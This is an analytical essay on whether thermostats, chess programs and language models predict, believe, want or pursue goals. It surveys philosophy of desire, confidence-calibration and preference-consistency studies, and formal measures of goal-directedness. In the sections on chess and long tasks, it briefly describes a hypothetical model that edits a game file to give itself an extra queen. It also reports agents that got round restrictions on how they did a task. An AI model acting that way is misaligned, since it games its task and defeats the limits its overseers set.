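Predictive processing is a family of theories in which correction happens within a single brain, many times a second. *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction* (Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens, 2025) describes how higher levels of the brain send predictions down to lower ones, which compare them with input from the senses and send back only the difference. The brain can then reduce the error by changing its predictions, which is roughly what happens in perception, or by making the body act so that the predictions come true.

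Writers on predictive processing often call these predictions guesses. They fit the description of self-correction very well, but they aren't guesses in the way "Yale" is. Someone who looks at the inside of a mask usually sees a face that sticks out, even if she is holding the mask and knows it is hollow. If her visual system has guessed that the face sticks out, she hasn't, and she would bet against it. The visual system's guess isn't an answer to any question she has asked, and she can't withdraw it.

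Poth and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about the content of such predictions. Some treat them as degrees of belief in an inner model of the world, while others treat many of them as set points, like a thermostat's. On the second view, the body "predicts" a temperature of 37 degrees and shivers until it gets there. But a "prediction" like this has the direction of fit of a desire, and calling it a prediction hides the difference between the two.

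### Control without prediction

A simple cruise control can keep a car at a steady speed without predicting what the car will do. It measures the speed, subtracts it from the set speed and opens the throttle in proportion to the difference. On a hill the car slows, the difference grows and the throttle opens further, though nothing in the device detects the hill. On a steep enough descent the car speeds up even with the throttle shut, and the device keeps making the same calculation. Its designer used a model of the car to choose the proportion. The design may contain that model implicitly, as a shoe contains a model of a foot, but containing a model in this sense isn't enough for prediction.

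In a famous argument on the other side, Conant and Ashby (1970) offered a proof that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must share the structure of the system it regulates. They concluded that the brain must form models of its surroundings. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, by Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), points out that the proof doesn't cover good regulators that are more complicated than they need to be.

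The internal model principle, from control engineering, is a stricter result. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) explains that a controller can perfectly cancel a whole class of disturbances only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. To cancel a regular wave, it needs a part that oscillates at the same rate, as the slime mould seems to have. The principle applies only to perfect cancellation. Most thermostats let the temperature vary by a degree or so, and they contain no copy of the process that generates the weather.

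Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem of their own that covers every good regulator, but they change what "having a model" means. Suppose a thermostat is meant to keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. An observer lists pairs of thermostat and room states, chosen so that a system starting from any pair on the list stays on the list and the room stays within that range. When the switch is open, the observer says the thermostat "believes" the room is in one of the states paired with an open switch. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs attributed in this way always change consistently with what the sensor detects. They also say that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the thermostat.

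Their own example shows how little this requires. A doorstop succeeds at holding a door open, so under the theorem it has a belief about the door. But the doorstop has only one state, so its belief never changes, whatever the door does. They contrast it with a detective, whose attributed beliefs change with every clue and reflect what she knows. A thermostat is much closer to the doorstop than to the detective. Every controller has a model under some definition, so it is better to ask how much its states change with events and how much its success depends on those changes, which are both facts about the controller.

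### "Just a next-token predictor"

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander (2026) disputes the common claim that a language model can't really think because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). He argues that this claim confuses different levels of description. Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, but a person doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can decide never to have children even though his brain evolved for having them.

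The next level down is learning. Drawing on predictive processing, Alexander says a child's brain learns by predicting its next sensation, much as a model learns by predicting its next token. A child may learn addition partly because only addition correctly predicts what her teacher will say after "three plus three is". When she later does sums, she just carries the one. Alexander thinks a model trained on text may likewise do arithmetic without anything inside it that resembles wondering which word comes next.

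Alexander illustrates the mechanisms below this level with Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. To do this, the model has to track how many characters it has used. A separate signal for every possible count would be wasteful, and a single signal that grew with the count would be too imprecise. The researchers found that Claude represents the count as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions, and compares it with the length of the line by a kind of rotation. Alexander notes that the brain cells that track a person's location seem to use equally strange geometry, and people aren't aware of that either.

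The comparison with people depends on predictive processing, a theory of the brain. Poth and colleagues say it is still controversial whether this theory explains the mind as a whole, and Alexander himself calls the analogy close but not exact. If children learn addition mostly by some means other than predicting sensations, people aren't next-sensation predictors in the sense he needs. His main point would still hold, because evolution is enough to show that what a process selects for needn't be what its products think about.

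Once developers have trained a model with rewards as well as on text, there is often no existing text for it to predict. Its probabilities determine what it will write next, so they are at least as much like a choice as like a forecast. This weakens the objection that a model's output differs from a person's speech because the model produces a probability for each token, while a person just says something.

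The argument shows that "it only predicts the next token" is a bad reason for denying that a model thinks, but it gives no positive reason for saying that a model does think. The work on line breaks found an intricate mechanism for counting characters, which might or might not amount to thought. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* goes further and argues that good prediction eventually requires a model of the world. A doctor who writes that a bat farmer came in with a cough and then developed a fever only has to record what happened. A program that has to predict "developed a fever" from the words before it has a harder job, and to do it really well it must have something like a theory of the disease. This is plausible for cases that differ from anything in the training text. Where the same phrases recur often, the program only needs to know that "cough" and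 "fever" go together.

### Whose confidence?

Even if a model guesses, the probability it gives a word isn't the same as its confidence that a claim is true. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia and the model gives 60 per cent to "Canberra" and 35 per cent to "The". The 35 per cent isn't necessarily doubt about Canberra, since the model may well be about to write "The capital is Canberra". A model can also give a high probability to a false sentence, such as "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon", just because people often write it.

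Models also usually pick each word at random, in proportion to its probability. A model that gave Latif's four schools the percentages above would answer "NYU" about one time in eight, though no sensible person with those degrees of confidence would ever guess it. Developers can set the model to always take the most probable word, but that doesn't change what it has learned about law schools.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) separates a model's credence, or degree of confidence, from the probabilities with which it produces text. People can observe only the text probabilities. The paper treats credence as a standard to compare the model with, without assuming that the model has any. It tests whether the model's answers to logically related questions could all come from one consistent set of credences.

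The results of such tests are mixed. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models could often estimate how likely their own answers were to be right, but Freedman and Toni found in 2025 that the confidence models report breaks basic rules of probability. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) gives an example from questions with four possible answers. Only one answer could be right, so a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100 per cent. Depending on how the experimenters measured confidence, the average total was between about 135 and 243 per cent when the user proposed the answer, and between about 198 and 315 per cent when the answer appeared as the model's own.

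People do this too, up to a point. When psychologists ask separately about several rival explanations, the probabilities people give often add up to more than 100 per cent. The effect of who proposed the answer is more damaging, because whether an answer is true doesn't depend on who gave it. These numbers at least partly measure a model's tendency to stand by whatever it seems to have said. People have this tendency as well, and we don't usually conclude that they have no beliefs. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found a similar failure. Models rightly became more confident when they saw evidence that supported the right answer, but irrelevant evidence, which should have made no difference, made them less confident.

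*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* reports a proposal by Herrmann and Levinstein that a model's states should count as beliefs only if they are accurate, coherent, uniform across different subjects and actually used. When someone asks a model how sure it is, the number it prints might not affect anything else it does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) claims that confidence does affect what models do. The experiments also had models rate their earlier answers on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

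If that claim holds up, some models have an internal state that varies with how likely they are to be right and helps determine what they do. Acting on such a state is much closer to guessing than just producing a probable word is. Someone who asks such a model about Latif could check whether the state that makes it say "Yale" also makes it look up his plans before posting a letter there. They could also check whether the model becomes less ready to post the letter after learning that he has been flat-hunting near Harvard.

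## What counts as a desire

If a language model looked up Latif's plans before posting his letter, it would be acting on its confidence, but it might not want the letter to reach him. Whether it wants that depends on what a desire is, and philosophers disagree about that too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) starts from what usually happens when someone wants something. If Nora wants tea, she will normally make some, enjoy the thought of it, dislike being without it, keep thinking about it and believe that a cup would be a good idea. According to most theories, wanting consists of one of these effects, and the others usually accompany it.

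### Being ready to act

In the simplest form of the most widely held theory, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. But a woman who stutters is disposed to stutter, and she doesn't want to. On the philosopher Michael Smith's account, which avoids this problem, to want tea is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to produce it. A blog post, Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018), quotes a similar definition that Robert Stalnaker gave in 1984. For Stalnaker, a person wants something if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if her beliefs were true. So Nora wants tea when she puts the kettle on, even if the tea tin is empty and she doesn't know it.

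Smith's and Stalnaker's definitions give different results for the thermostat. When it believes, in McCarthy's sense, that the room is too cold, it turns on the heating, which tends to bring the room to 20 degrees if the belief is true. This meets Stalnaker's definition. So does its behaviour in the candle case, because turning off the heating would be right if the room were as warm as the thermostat believes. Smith's definition requires a belief about what the heating will do, and none of the three beliefs McCarthy ascribed to the thermostat is about that. A chess program works out what is likely to follow from each move, so it meets Smith's definition if its calculations count as beliefs.

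Dennis Stampe objected to Smith's kind of theory with the example of a nervous tennis player. The player believes he will double-fault if he serves in a certain way, and the thought makes him so anxious that he serves in that way. He does what he believes will cause a double fault, but he doesn't want one. Millikan and Papineau can answer that a desire has the *function* of bringing about its object, whereas a worry about double-faulting doesn't have the function of causing double faults. This answer works less well for Radioman, another standard counterexample. A demon has put a chip in his brain that makes him turn on any radio he believes he can turn on. If he has no interest in hearing anything, it is odd to say he wants the radios on, even though the chip's function is to make him turn them on.

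The action theory may also exclude some desires. A student can want a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does, or wish that she had never been born, and no action of hers would help bring about either. Defenders of the theory can call these cases wishes and reserve the word "desire" for wants that someone could act on.

### The Weather Watchers

Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) quotes Galen Strawson's 1994 description of the Weather Watchers, imaginary intelligent creatures that are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts and emotions, but they can't behave in any way and aren't even disposed to. If one of them dreads rain all night and is delighted when the sun comes up, it seems to have wanted the sun, even though it couldn't act on that desire.

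Strawson's description says that the Weather Watchers have desires, so the story can't prove that they do. But most readers who heard only about the dread and the delight would probably assume the desires as well. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, however, argue in a 2017 paper that nobody desires something if she thinks nothing she could do would help bring it about, so the Weather Watchers want nothing.

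Döring and Eker say that nobody desires what she thinks is already the case, since there is nothing left for her to do. If a woman wants God to exist, comes to believe that God does exist, and later loses her faith, their view implies that her desire vanished when she started to believe and reappeared when she stopped. As Atheist Ethicist says, it makes more sense that she wanted the same thing throughout.

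A defender of the action theory could instead say that the Weather Watchers would bring out the sun if they were able to, so they do have the disposition. Milligan objects in *Whimsical Desires* that if a disposition to act can depend on a condition as broad as "if she were able", then everyone who wants anything automatically has one, and we learn nothing about desire from the theory.

Strawson himself ties wanting to feeling. On a simple version of his view, to want sunshine is to be disposed to feel pleased when the sun seems to be out and displeased when it doesn't. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks that the Weather Watchers defeat the action theory but finds little argument for the link with feeling. An argument against the link is that people seem to feel pleased *because* they have got what they wanted, and a cause is different from its effect. If Strawson is right, no machine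 wants anything unless it is conscious.

### Seeing a reason

T. M. Scanlon thinks that when a desire moves someone to act, it is a judgement that she has a reason to do what she does. He also describes desires that direct a person's attention. For example, a man who wants a new coat keeps noticing how worn his old one is and how warm the ones in the shop window look, and each of these strikes him as a reason to buy a new one.

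Animals are a problem for any theory of this kind. A rat wants to get away from a cat, but it probably doesn't judge that anything is good or that it has a reason to run. Language models raise nearly the opposite problem, since they can list reasons for buying a coat more fluently than most shoppers. But listing reasons on request is no sign that the coat keeps coming to mind, as it does for a shopper who wants it, even when he is trying to think about something else.

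### Learning from rewards

Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, names action, pleasure and learning as the three main candidates for the essence of desire, and favours learning. On his theory, a creature wants something if it uses its representation of that thing to drive reward-based learning, which makes the creature more likely to repeat whatever led to the reward. For example, if a child tidies her room more often after being praised for it, because her brain treats the praise as a reward, then she wants the praise.

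Schroeder uses neuroscience to argue that the brain's reward system, which releases dopamine, is the common cause of the actions, pleasures and thoughts that people associate with desire. Carolyn Morillo took the activity of this system to be pleasure itself. But rats that have lost the system still seem to enjoy the taste of food, and some drugs cause pleasure without acting on it, so the evidence favours Schroeder. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, though, his theory has the strange result that a creature could want sunny days without doing anything to get them, like a Weather Watcher, and without even feeling anything about them. Schroeder has to reply that science can discover what desire is, as it did with water, even if the answer surprises people.

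In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin examines which machines learn from rewards in a way that gives them goals. He asks what makes something an agent, which isn't quite the same as what makes it want things, but his answer is useful for Schroeder's theory. He compares two kinds of training. In supervised learning, the system receives the correct answer after each attempt. AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorted images into 1,000 categories, learned this way, and the label it gave one image had no effect on which image came next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a number, the reward, and its actions affect the situation it faces next. A program called DQN learned to play Atari video games this way, with the score as its reward.

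An action can be worth taking even if it earns nothing immediately, so DQN estimates the total reward that will follow each possible action. After each step it corrects its estimate in the direction of this error:

error = reward + γ × (estimate for the best next action) − (estimate for the action just taken)

Here γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a program in a maze can turn left, which earns 1 point and ends the game, or turn right, which earns nothing but leads to a lever worth 10 points. All its estimates start at 0, and γ is 0.9. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the program corrects each estimate by the whole error.

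| Step | Error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Turns left | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Left: 1 |
| Turns right for the first time | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | Right: 0 |
| Pulls the lever | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | Lever: 10 |
| Turns right for the second time | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | Right: 9 |

The program will now turn right, because turning right leads to the lever. Butlin holds that a system is an agent only if it learned to act through a process that is sensitive to such connections between actions and their results. DQN meets this condition. AlexNet doesn't, and neither does a program that plans its moves from a model its programmers gave it, since that program hasn't learned anything. An ordinary chess program therefore isn't an agent, but one that learned from its own games is, even if the two play the same moves. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) goes further and says that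 learners that also look ahead using a model of their surroundings may reasonably count as acting for reasons.

A language model trained only on text fails Butlin's test, because the words it predicts during training don't affect which words come next. He also denies that a system trained by supervised learning to copy everything an agent does is itself an agent. A model that has learned to write like a person with ambitions by training on such people's writing looks like a copy of this kind. But if developers reward a model for a whole answer, its first words affect what it can write next, and the reward depends on how the answer turns out. That seems to meet Butlin's conditions. Developers now also reward models for finishing long tasks, which meets the conditions more clearly.

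Once people are using the model, it usually no longer learns from rewards. Butlin thinks such a system is still an agent, because its earlier learning explains what it does now. Schroeder's definition is in the present tense, and taken literally it implies that the model stopped wanting anything when its training ended. That would be surprising, since ending the training doesn't change how the model behaves.

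### Six cases and four theories

| | Action | Pleasure | Seeing a reason | Learning from rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | For Stalnaker but not for Smith | No | No | No |
| Bacterium | For Stalnaker but not for Smith | Only if it feels | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes, if it has beliefs | Only if it feels | No | Only if it learns from its games |
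| Language model | Yes, if it has beliefs and acts on them | Only if it feels | Disputed | Only with training by reward |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two people can know everything about how a thermostat works and still disagree about whether it wants the room at 20 degrees, if one follows Stalnaker and the other Smith. The bacterium's results for action depend on treating its response to sugar as a belief. It may be better to say that the bacterium has something simpler than a desire. Butlin argued in 2017 that even human hunger is a basic drive rather than a desire, according to the summary on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work.

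Some philosophers say that a creature has a desire if it has *enough* of several features, such as action, pleasure, attention and learning. This works for people, in whom these features nearly always occur together. But a machine can have some without the others, and the theory doesn't specify how many are enough.

### "Computers don't want"

Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" in a sense close to the action theory. In *Learning to Want*, another online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say an AI wants an outcome if it reliably steers towards that outcome, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change. The AI needn't have feelings or anything like a human desire.

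The computer scientist Lance Fortnow argues in *Computers Don't Want* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that a computer follows a set of simple instructions and has no wants. The results can be too complex for anyone to understand. He cites Rice's theorem, which implies there is no general way to work out from a program's code how it will behave. But he thinks people shouldn't mistake their own failure to understand a program for evidence that it has desires. He attributes an AI's apparent pursuit of goals to its training. He also complains that Yudkowsky and Soares begin by saying people can reason about AI *as though* it had wants, and then treat it as something that acts in its own interest.

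Several readers replied that a brain may also be following simple rules at some level, and asked what Fortnow thinks people have that computers lack. His argument from instructions seems to rule out desires in people too, since, as List noted, a person's cells are also mechanical. The point about training is no stronger than Jaeger's point about who supplies a program's goals, since a trained sheepdog still has wants of its own.

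Fortnow's complaint about "as though" is better, because evidence that a system steers towards an outcome is not evidence that it would mind failing. The abstract of a talk on *Desire homuncularism* suggests that complex desires must be built out of simpler ones, and that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, doesn't "really care" about winning because it lacks those simpler desires. Current language models may lack them too. The abstract adds that an AI that was indifferent to its goals would seem more like a tool. But not caring doesn't make AlphaGo easier to beat, and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about danger depends only on what an AI will do.

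Much of this dispute is about the word "want". Fortnow could accept every prediction that Yudkowsky and Soares make about a machine's behaviour and still refuse to say that it wants anything. Either use of the word is reasonable, as long as the same standard is applied to people. But the dispute is also about danger, because Fortnow expects less of it from AI's own hostile goals than from how people use AI. Whether he is right depends on what AI systems steer towards and how far they will go to reach it.

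### Tipping over the chessboard

If a man who is losing to a chess program tips over the board, the program does nothing to stop him or save the game. An online essay, *Chess bots do not have goals*, gives other examples. The program doesn't protest an opponent's illegal move, set traps aimed at weak players or look for more games to win. Its training rewarded none of these things. The essay accepts that the program is very good at winning with legal moves. But many goals would produce the same legal moves, and only a few of them would also make the program defend the board.

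A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, replied that chess programs have goals but are narrow, and that they are safe because they can choose only from a small set of moves. The institute had used chess to show that a machine can keep pursuing one goal through a long game, and the staff member had never heard anyone there say that a chess program would become dangerous with enough training. The author answered that something has a goal only if a simple description of that goal explains what it does in the wider world, and "trying to win" doesn't explain what a chess program does once the board has fallen on the floor.

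The chess program has no arms, so its inaction doesn't show that it doesn't care about the board. A Weather Watcher can't do anything about the rain either, but it can still care about it. But if engineers gave the program a robot arm, it would use the arm only to move pieces. The program doesn't represent the table, the man or the possibility that he might cheat. So if it wants anything, it wants the positions in its calculations to end in checkmate. The program will do the same thing next whether we call this a narrow goal or no goal at all.

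The factual question is how widely a system keeps steering towards the same outcome, and systems can differ in this. A language model that is told to win at chess and has access to the computer's files might, if it is losing, edit the file that stores the position to give itself an extra queen. It would then be steering towards a win by means other than legal moves, which an ordinary chess program can't do. Even so, it might stop steering towards chess wins once the game ended.

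In 2023 Soares argued that wanting, in this behavioural sense, comes with the ability to carry out long tasks. AI systems at the time were bad at large projects and didn't seem to want much, which he thought were more or less the same fact. He reasoned that obstacles keep disrupting long plans, so anything that completes them must be good at returning to its target. He added that this target might not be the one people had trained it to pursue. Critics replied that a system could be excellent at planning for whatever goal its instructions named, and would pursue a different goal if someone changed the instructions. They thought arguments about danger had to assume a goal that people couldn't change so easily.

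Since then, developers have built agents out of language models that work on software for hours at a time. These agents often find another way when a test fails or a tool is missing, so Soares was largely right that longer tasks would bring more of this behaviour. Some have also got round restrictions on how they could do a task, which is much closer to saving an overturned board than anything a chess program does. The critics still have a point, because an agent's task usually comes from its instructions and usually changes when they do. An agent's persistence at one task therefore doesn't settle whether it has any aim that would last beyond that task.

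### Do language models have stable preferences?

If a language model had an aim that persisted when its instructions changed, the aim would probably show up as a preference that stayed the same when questions were reworded. *Utility Engineering* (2025) claims that large language models have coherent value systems that go beyond repeating biases from their training. Researchers test claims like this by asking a model to choose between two options at a time and checking whether one ranking explains all its choices. They usually allow for some randomness by giving each option a score and assuming that the scores vary slightly by chance at each comparison.

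Small changes to a question can alter a model's answers. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the values that models favoured in short answers to everyday dilemmas with those they favoured when they had to give five or ten arguments. How well the two matched depended on the number of arguments. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) had 30 models choose between short-term and long-term options over ten periods. It changed the labels from "a" and "b" to "x" and "y", swapped the order of the options and described the situation in eight ways. Some models' preference for the long-term option changed by more than 20 percentage points between descriptions, while others' barely changed.

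*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok, with pairs of short stories. Each story described someone violating one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or fairness, and the model had to say which violation was worse. There were six sets of stories, ranging from more to less severe. Every model saw each set twice, with the order within the pairs reversed the second time, which gave 60 sets of choices.

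In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more likely choices fitted a single ranking of the seven principles. Tossing a coin for each of the 21 pairs of principles would give a consistent ranking only about once in 416 attempts. But the rankings were rarely firm. There were only eight sets in which the model gave the choice that fitted the ranking a probability of at least 90 per cent in every pair.

The rankings also depended heavily on which story came first. Of the 30 combinations of a model and a set of stories, 26 gave a different ranking, or different inconsistencies, when Wasson and colleagues reversed the order. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in the original order and as the second least serious in the reversed order. If the principles came in a fixed sequence, a model that always chose the first story could produce a perfectly consistent ranking, and reversing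 the order would reverse that ranking. So some of the consistency within a set may come from the order of the stories rather than the principles.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models had neat and very similar rankings, which also resembled those of most people. But the averages hid the fact that the models' choices in individual sets didn't match these rankings. Anyone who saw only the averages would conclude that the models shared a stable set of values.

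People's moral choices also change with the order of the options, so a model whose choices do the same may still have preferences. Wasson and colleagues also used the probabilities of the first word of each answer, before the model had done any reasoning, and a model that reasons first may choose differently.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, offer a more favourable explanation of inconsistency. They gave seven models every possible pair from lists of 50 items, presenting each pair in four wordings and both orders. The models had to choose the funnier joke, the larger American city, the isotope with the longer half-life or the person a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

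If a model had one ranking and some independent randomness, its choices would follow a strict rule. For example, if it picked A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. The models broke this rule much more than randomness could explain, even when Chawla and colleagues analysed each wording and order separately.

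Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several rankings, each consistent, and use different ones for different answers. If a third of its answers follow the ranking A, B, C, a third follow B, C, A and a third follow C, A, B, it will pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each two times in three. Its overall preferences are then circular, although each ranking is consistent. In many cases, a mixture of this kind predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. Chawla and colleagues say that the models behave *as if* they had these rankings, and that this doesn't show how they work inside.

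A mixture of rankings may sometimes reflect several ways of being mistaken, or different guesses about what the question means, rather than different sets of values that the model took from the people whose writing it learned from. One ranking was enough to account for Gemma 4 31B's moral choices, but it took nearly five to account for OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two cities was bigger, which is a question of fact that doesn't depend on anyone's values. (Chawla and colleagues' method is less reliable when there are as many as five rankings.)

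Wasson and colleagues also checked whether a mixture of rankings could explain the models' moral choices, and it could in only 13 of the 60 sets. This is consistent with Chawla and colleagues' findings, because a mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking without fitting them exactly. But neither a single ranking nor a mixture accounts for everything the models chose.

A stable ranking wouldn't settle whether a system has desires. An ordinary chess program can score the same two positions a thousand times, in either order, and always score the same one higher. On Smith's theory this may be part of wanting to win, while on Strawson's it has nothing to do with wanting unless the program would be pleased to win.

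## Measuring whether a system pursues a goal

It may be easier to find out whether a system is pursuing a goal than whether it has desires. Since 2018, several research groups have tried to detect goal pursuit with calculations and experiments instead of intuition. Many of them start from Dennett's idea that a system has goals if people can predict it better by assuming it does.

### Ten junctions

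Suppose a driverless van comes to ten junctions, each with two branches, and takes the shorter way to the hospital every time. To find out whether it is heading there, we can write two descriptions of the van and calculate how probable the ten turns are under each.

If the van chooses at random, like someone tossing a coin, the probability is ½ multiplied by itself ten times, which is 1/1,024. Suppose instead that the van is heading for one of eight places, all equally likely, and that it takes the shorter way there 90 per cent of the time. If only the hospital fits the turns, the probability is about

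⅛ × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.044

This is about 45 times as high. Someone who first thought the two descriptions equally likely should now be about 98 per cent sure that the van has a destination, while someone who first gave a destination a 1 per cent chance should now be about 31 per cent sure.

The number of possible goals also matters, but it matters little once there is enough evidence. If the van could be heading for any of 1,000 places, the probability of its turns under the description with a goal falls to about 0.00035, and the coin becomes the better description. But if the van takes the shorter way to the hospital at ten more junctions, the description with a goal is better again, by about 130 to one.

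More evidence of the same sort can't distinguish a goal description from a rival that predicts the same turns. Suppose the roads have painted lines in eight colours, the blue line happens to lead to the hospital, and the van might be a machine that follows one of the colours 90 per cent of the time. This description also gives the ten turns a probability of 0.044, so the goal description no longer has any advantage, and it wouldn't gain one after a thousand junctions. To tell the two apart, someone would have to repaint the blue line so that it led elsewhere.

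### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a general method for judging whether a system is better described as an agent or a device. It describes a device by how it responds to its inputs, and an agent by what it is trying to achieve. Any system can be described in both ways. The method starts by treating the two descriptions as equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, to work out which one the system's behaviour supports.

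A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a curve. For a thermostat, the mechanical description "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. One of AlphaGo's networks can play Go well without looking ahead, but "it wants to win at Go" is still the simpler description, because a mechanical one would be a huge list of numbers.

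Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle follows a table that gives its next move for each combination of its last move and what is in front of it. Described as an agent, it heads for one of the balloons and usually takes the best route. The results below come from their published likelihoods.

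| What the triangle does | Better description | How many times more probable it makes the path |
|---|---|---|
| Goes round in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 |

The random path shows that "device" may be only the better of two poor descriptions. A model that gave each direction a probability of one quarter would have made that path about 20 times as probable as the device description did, but the comparison didn't include that model.

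On another path, the triangle heads for the magenta balloon, changes course before reaching it and goes to the green one. If an agent has to keep the same goal throughout, the device description of this path is better by about a trillion to one. If an agent can change goals, the agent description is better by about 700 trillion to one.

The triangle also sometimes follows the walls. Orseau and colleagues found that a simple rule, to turn when there is a wall in front, describes this much better than any goal on their list. But the list contained only the four balloons, so they didn't test the goal a spectator might suggest, which is to avoid the walls.

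Orseau and colleagues also considered a list of devices that includes every possible computer program, with more weight on short programs. Some of these programs calculate what an agent with a given goal would do and then do it, so the device description can never do worse than the agent description by more than a fixed factor, however long people watch. Penalising slow programs reduces this problem, but everything may then look like an agent, because agents aren't penalised for the computation their planning requires. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest penalising goals as well. Whoever runs the test chooses the size of these penalties.

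### Beliefs that fit together

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that a system's inner workings are fully known and ask whether its physical states could consistently stand for beliefs, rather than comparing predictions. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the decider can't see the whole situation.) An interpretation map assigns each internal state a set of probabilities about something outside the system. When a signal changes the internal state, the new state's probabilities must be the ones Bayes' rule would give.

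In one of their examples, the machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which the interpretation treats as the probability that something hidden is in condition A rather than B. Suppose the number is 0.5. According to the interpretation, the hidden thing stays in A half the time and moves from B to A 40 per cent of the time, so the chance that it will be in A next is 0.45. A certain signal arrives 90 per cent of the time in A and 40 per cent of the time in B. If the signal arrives, Bayes' rule gives

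(0.45 × 0.9) ÷ (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648

The machine's own rule has no term for anything hidden. It multiplies its number by 5, adds 60, divides 72 by the result and subtracts the answer from 1.8. Starting from 0.5, this also gives 0.648. If it had given 0.7, the interpretation would have failed.

To count as an agent, a system must also choose the best action for some goal, given the beliefs the interpretation assigns to it. Biehl and Virgo require these beliefs to be consistent but not correct, so the hidden thing doesn't have to exist. A system can therefore be wrong about the world, but what it is wrong about depends on the interpretation. The test is so strict that a person would fail it, because nobody updates all their beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule. Biehl and Virgo say they made these assumptions for precision, not because living things meet them.

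### Goals for everything

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, which first appeared in 2024, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) assume that an observer knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs. They then look for combinations of an imagined world and a goal for which those responses would be the best possible. This requires no knowledge of how the system works inside.

They prove that every system has at least one such combination, though it may be trivial. If a system responds without randomness, there is always a combination for which *only* its actual responses are best. For example, we could say a thermostat believes that a single wrong click would make success permanently impossible. This belief fits every click the thermostat makes, but it is as useless as the desire Dennett invented for his lectern.

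McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because it implies that an observer can't recognise agents by any special feature of their behaviour. They see it as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues' method. One possible answer is that the thermostat's imaginary fear takes at least as long to describe as its clicks do, so a method that favours simple goals would give that fear little weight. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework can't be used to judge which attributions are better, and suspect that the answer involves limits on memory and reasoning.

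Their framework also shows how closely beliefs and goals depend on each other. Suppose a man wants at least one letter to reach an old friend. He thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that she lives in Leeds and a 10 per cent chance that she lives in York. He writes to Leeds and can't tell whether she got the letter. If he writes again, he should write to York, because if she lives in Leeds she already has the first one. Someone who saw only the second letter would conclude that he thinks she lives in York. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always update the beliefs she attributes to an ideal agent in this way, as if the agent hadn't yet succeeded, even when it can't tell whether it has.

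### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum-entropy goal-directedness, where entropy means randomness. The method models a system by assuming only how good it is at reaching a goal and treating its behaviour as otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better this model predicts the system's choices than pure chance does.

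In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a piece of cheese is to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Under the logarithmic rule for grading forecasts, an 80 per cent forecast loses 0.72 bits on average and a 50 per cent forecast loses 1 bit. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.28 bits, or 0.19 in the natural logarithms that MacDermott and colleagues use. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit, or 0.69 in their units. By the same measure, a van that always took the shorter way at ten junctions would score 10 bits, and one that did so nine times out of ten would score about 5.3.

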